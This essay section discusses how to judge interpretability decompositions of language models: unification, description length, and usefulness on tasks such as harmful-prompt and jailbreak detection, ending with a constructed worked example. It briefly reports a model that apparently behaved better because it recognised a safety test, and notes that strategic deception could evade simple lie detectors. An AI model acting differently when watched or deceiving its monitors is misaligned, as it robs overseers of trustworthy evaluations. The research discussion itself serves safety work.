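Suppose E gives each of two observations a probability of 1/2, but implies that they occur together or not at all. The probability of both is then 1/2, while the product of their separate probabilities is 1/4. The ratio is 2, so the co-explanation is one bit. Unification is the average co-explanation over the data that might have been observed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think circuit research neglects unification, because researchers usually explain each behaviour separately and give no extra credit to circuits that share parts. Induction heads, which models reuse for many tasks, are an exception.

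One proposal is to choose between explanations mainly by three virtues, which include fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation predicts data that the people who devised it didn't have. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it improves the balance between its fit and its complexity. Some autoencoder features make an explanation easier to vary because they contribute to the reconstruction but hardly affect the model's later computation, so someone could change their amounts without making worse predictions of the model's behaviour.

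The third of these virtues is simplicity, which they say has several measures that may rank explanations differently. One counts the entities an explanation mentions, and another is the length of the shortest description in bits. To see the difference, compare a coarse dictionary of 1,024 features, of which 8 are active on a typical token, with a fine dictionary of 1,048,576 features, of which 5 are active. By the number of active features, the fine dictionary is simpler. But naming one feature takes 10 bits in the coarse dictionary and 20 in the fine one. If each feature's amount takes another 4 bits, the descriptions are

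8 × (10 + 4) = 112 bits and 5 × (20 + 4) = 120 bits,

so the coarse dictionary is simpler by this measure.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour description length for autoencoders. They report that using it in place of sparsity prevented unwanted feature splitting and gave a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary. The result still depends on details such as how many bits each amount takes. At 10 bits each, the totals would be 160 and 150, and the fine dictionary would give the shorter description. The calculation also leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes description length as a general standard for decompositions, but acknowledges that the usual measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and are therefore a poor model of people. The shortest description of a network may therefore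 be too hard for anyone to follow.

Simplicity is also a doubtful sign of truth in a network with redundant mechanisms. If two pathways can each produce the right answer, the simplest explanation of the answer includes only one of them. That explanation fits every ordinary input and fails only when someone ablates the pathway it includes. Simplicity is therefore a better guide after such interventions than before them. Cummins' three marks also conflict with a preference for simplicity in one respect, because he finds an analysis more interesting if it involves more complex organisation.

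### Usefulness on downstream tasks

A good decomposition should let researchers do something they couldn't do before. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders by this standard in 2025. They expected a classifier based on a few features to ignore accidental patterns in its training data and so work better on new kinds of input.

The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a language model. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text designed to make the model comply. The jailbreaks in the test set were different from those in the training set. The researchers also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They scored each classifier by the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

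A linear probe trained on the model's activations scored over 0.999, even on the new jailbreaks. Classifiers based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Those based on several features could, but they did worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did slightly worse when the researchers trained it on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

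The features did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two kinds of prompt. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods without autoencoders gave similar results when used to find accidental patterns and low-quality data. The paper doesn't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

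Smith and colleagues reduced their work on autoencoders partly because of these results, though they can't say what caused them. The autoencoder may be bad at finding the model's concept of harmful intent. Or the model may have no single such concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended while the linear probe combines many concepts. The experiment is good evidence about which tool to use for this task, but it doesn't show which decomposition describes the model better. A linear probe is hardly a decomposition, since it picks out one direction and leaves the rest of the activations undivided.

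Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turns this experience into a general policy. The company's interpretability team no longer aims for complete reverse-engineering and now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are problems in today's models that resemble ones expected in future models. The team thinks even ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks should be judged by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, similarly proposes judging interpretability research by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field.

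Google DeepMind's main example is a safety test of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. Researchers at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this awareness. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better, but Google DeepMind still regards them as powerful tools for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

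Proxy tasks can also mislead. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" might do very well on a test and then miss a model that deceives strategically. Leo Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that if researchers don't know why a method works, they can't tell when it will stop working, and future models may be very different from current ones. He compares full understanding to using a debugger instead of adding print statements and guessing from what they show.

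Gao also argues that the ambitious approach is making progress. The circuit for indirect objects has 26 heads with 64 channels each, whereas his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But these circuits come from models that the team trained to be interpretable, so they don't show that ordinary models have equally simple ones. A commenter on Gao's post objects that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that an approach which settles for less should count as pragmatic. I think the two sides are therefore closer than their names suggest, and disagree mainly about how long to work on a decomposition before expecting it to be useful.

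### One choice under five standards

The following case is constructed, and all its numbers are invented. A company wants to detect when users ask its language model for medical advice. It can use the coarse dictionary of 1,024 features or the fine one of 1,048,576 from the earlier calculation. The coarse dictionary has one feature for medical questions. The fine one has a dozen, some for questions about doses and some for questions about symptoms. Researchers report three findings:

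- The model handles the two kinds of question separately. Changing the dose features alters its answers about doses, even for unfamiliar drugs, but not its answers about symptoms. Changing the coarse feature alters both.
- The coarse feature appears in all 20 autoencoders trained with different seeds. A typical dose feature appears in only 6 of 20, but the space that the dose features span appears in 19.
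- On unfamiliar prompts, the coarse feature is 93% accurate at detecting medical questions, the fine features are 90% accurate, and a linear probe on the activations is 98% accurate.

| Standard | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Fine dictionary | It matches how the model handles new questions |
| Pluralism | Coarse for detection, fine for explaining a wrong dose | The two purposes need different distinctions |
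| Unit as a hypothesis | The space spanned by the dose features | Single dose features are unstable, and the coarse feature mixes two mechanisms |
| Simplicity | Coarse by description length, fine by active features | 112 bits against 120, but 8 active features against 5 |
| Usefulness for detection | Neither dictionary | The linear probe is more accurate |

The fourth row covers only one of the explanatory virtues. The fine dictionary does better on fruitfulness, because researchers can use it to predict what happens when they intervene on questions about unfamiliar drugs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no fixed weights for combining the virtues, so two people who accept their list could still choose different dictionaries.

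A pluralist who cared only about detection would also prefer the linear probe if it were an option. The difference appears when the model recommends a dangerous dose and the company wants to know why. The probe can show that the question was medical, which the company already knew, but the dose features might show which part of the answer went wrong.

Some of the disagreement depends on the invented findings. If the model handled both kinds of question with one mechanism, realism would favour the coarse dictionary. Treating the unit as a hypothesis would favour it too, since the coarse feature is the most stable. The linear probe could still be the best detector, because its accuracy depends on what information the activations contain, not on how the model uses it.
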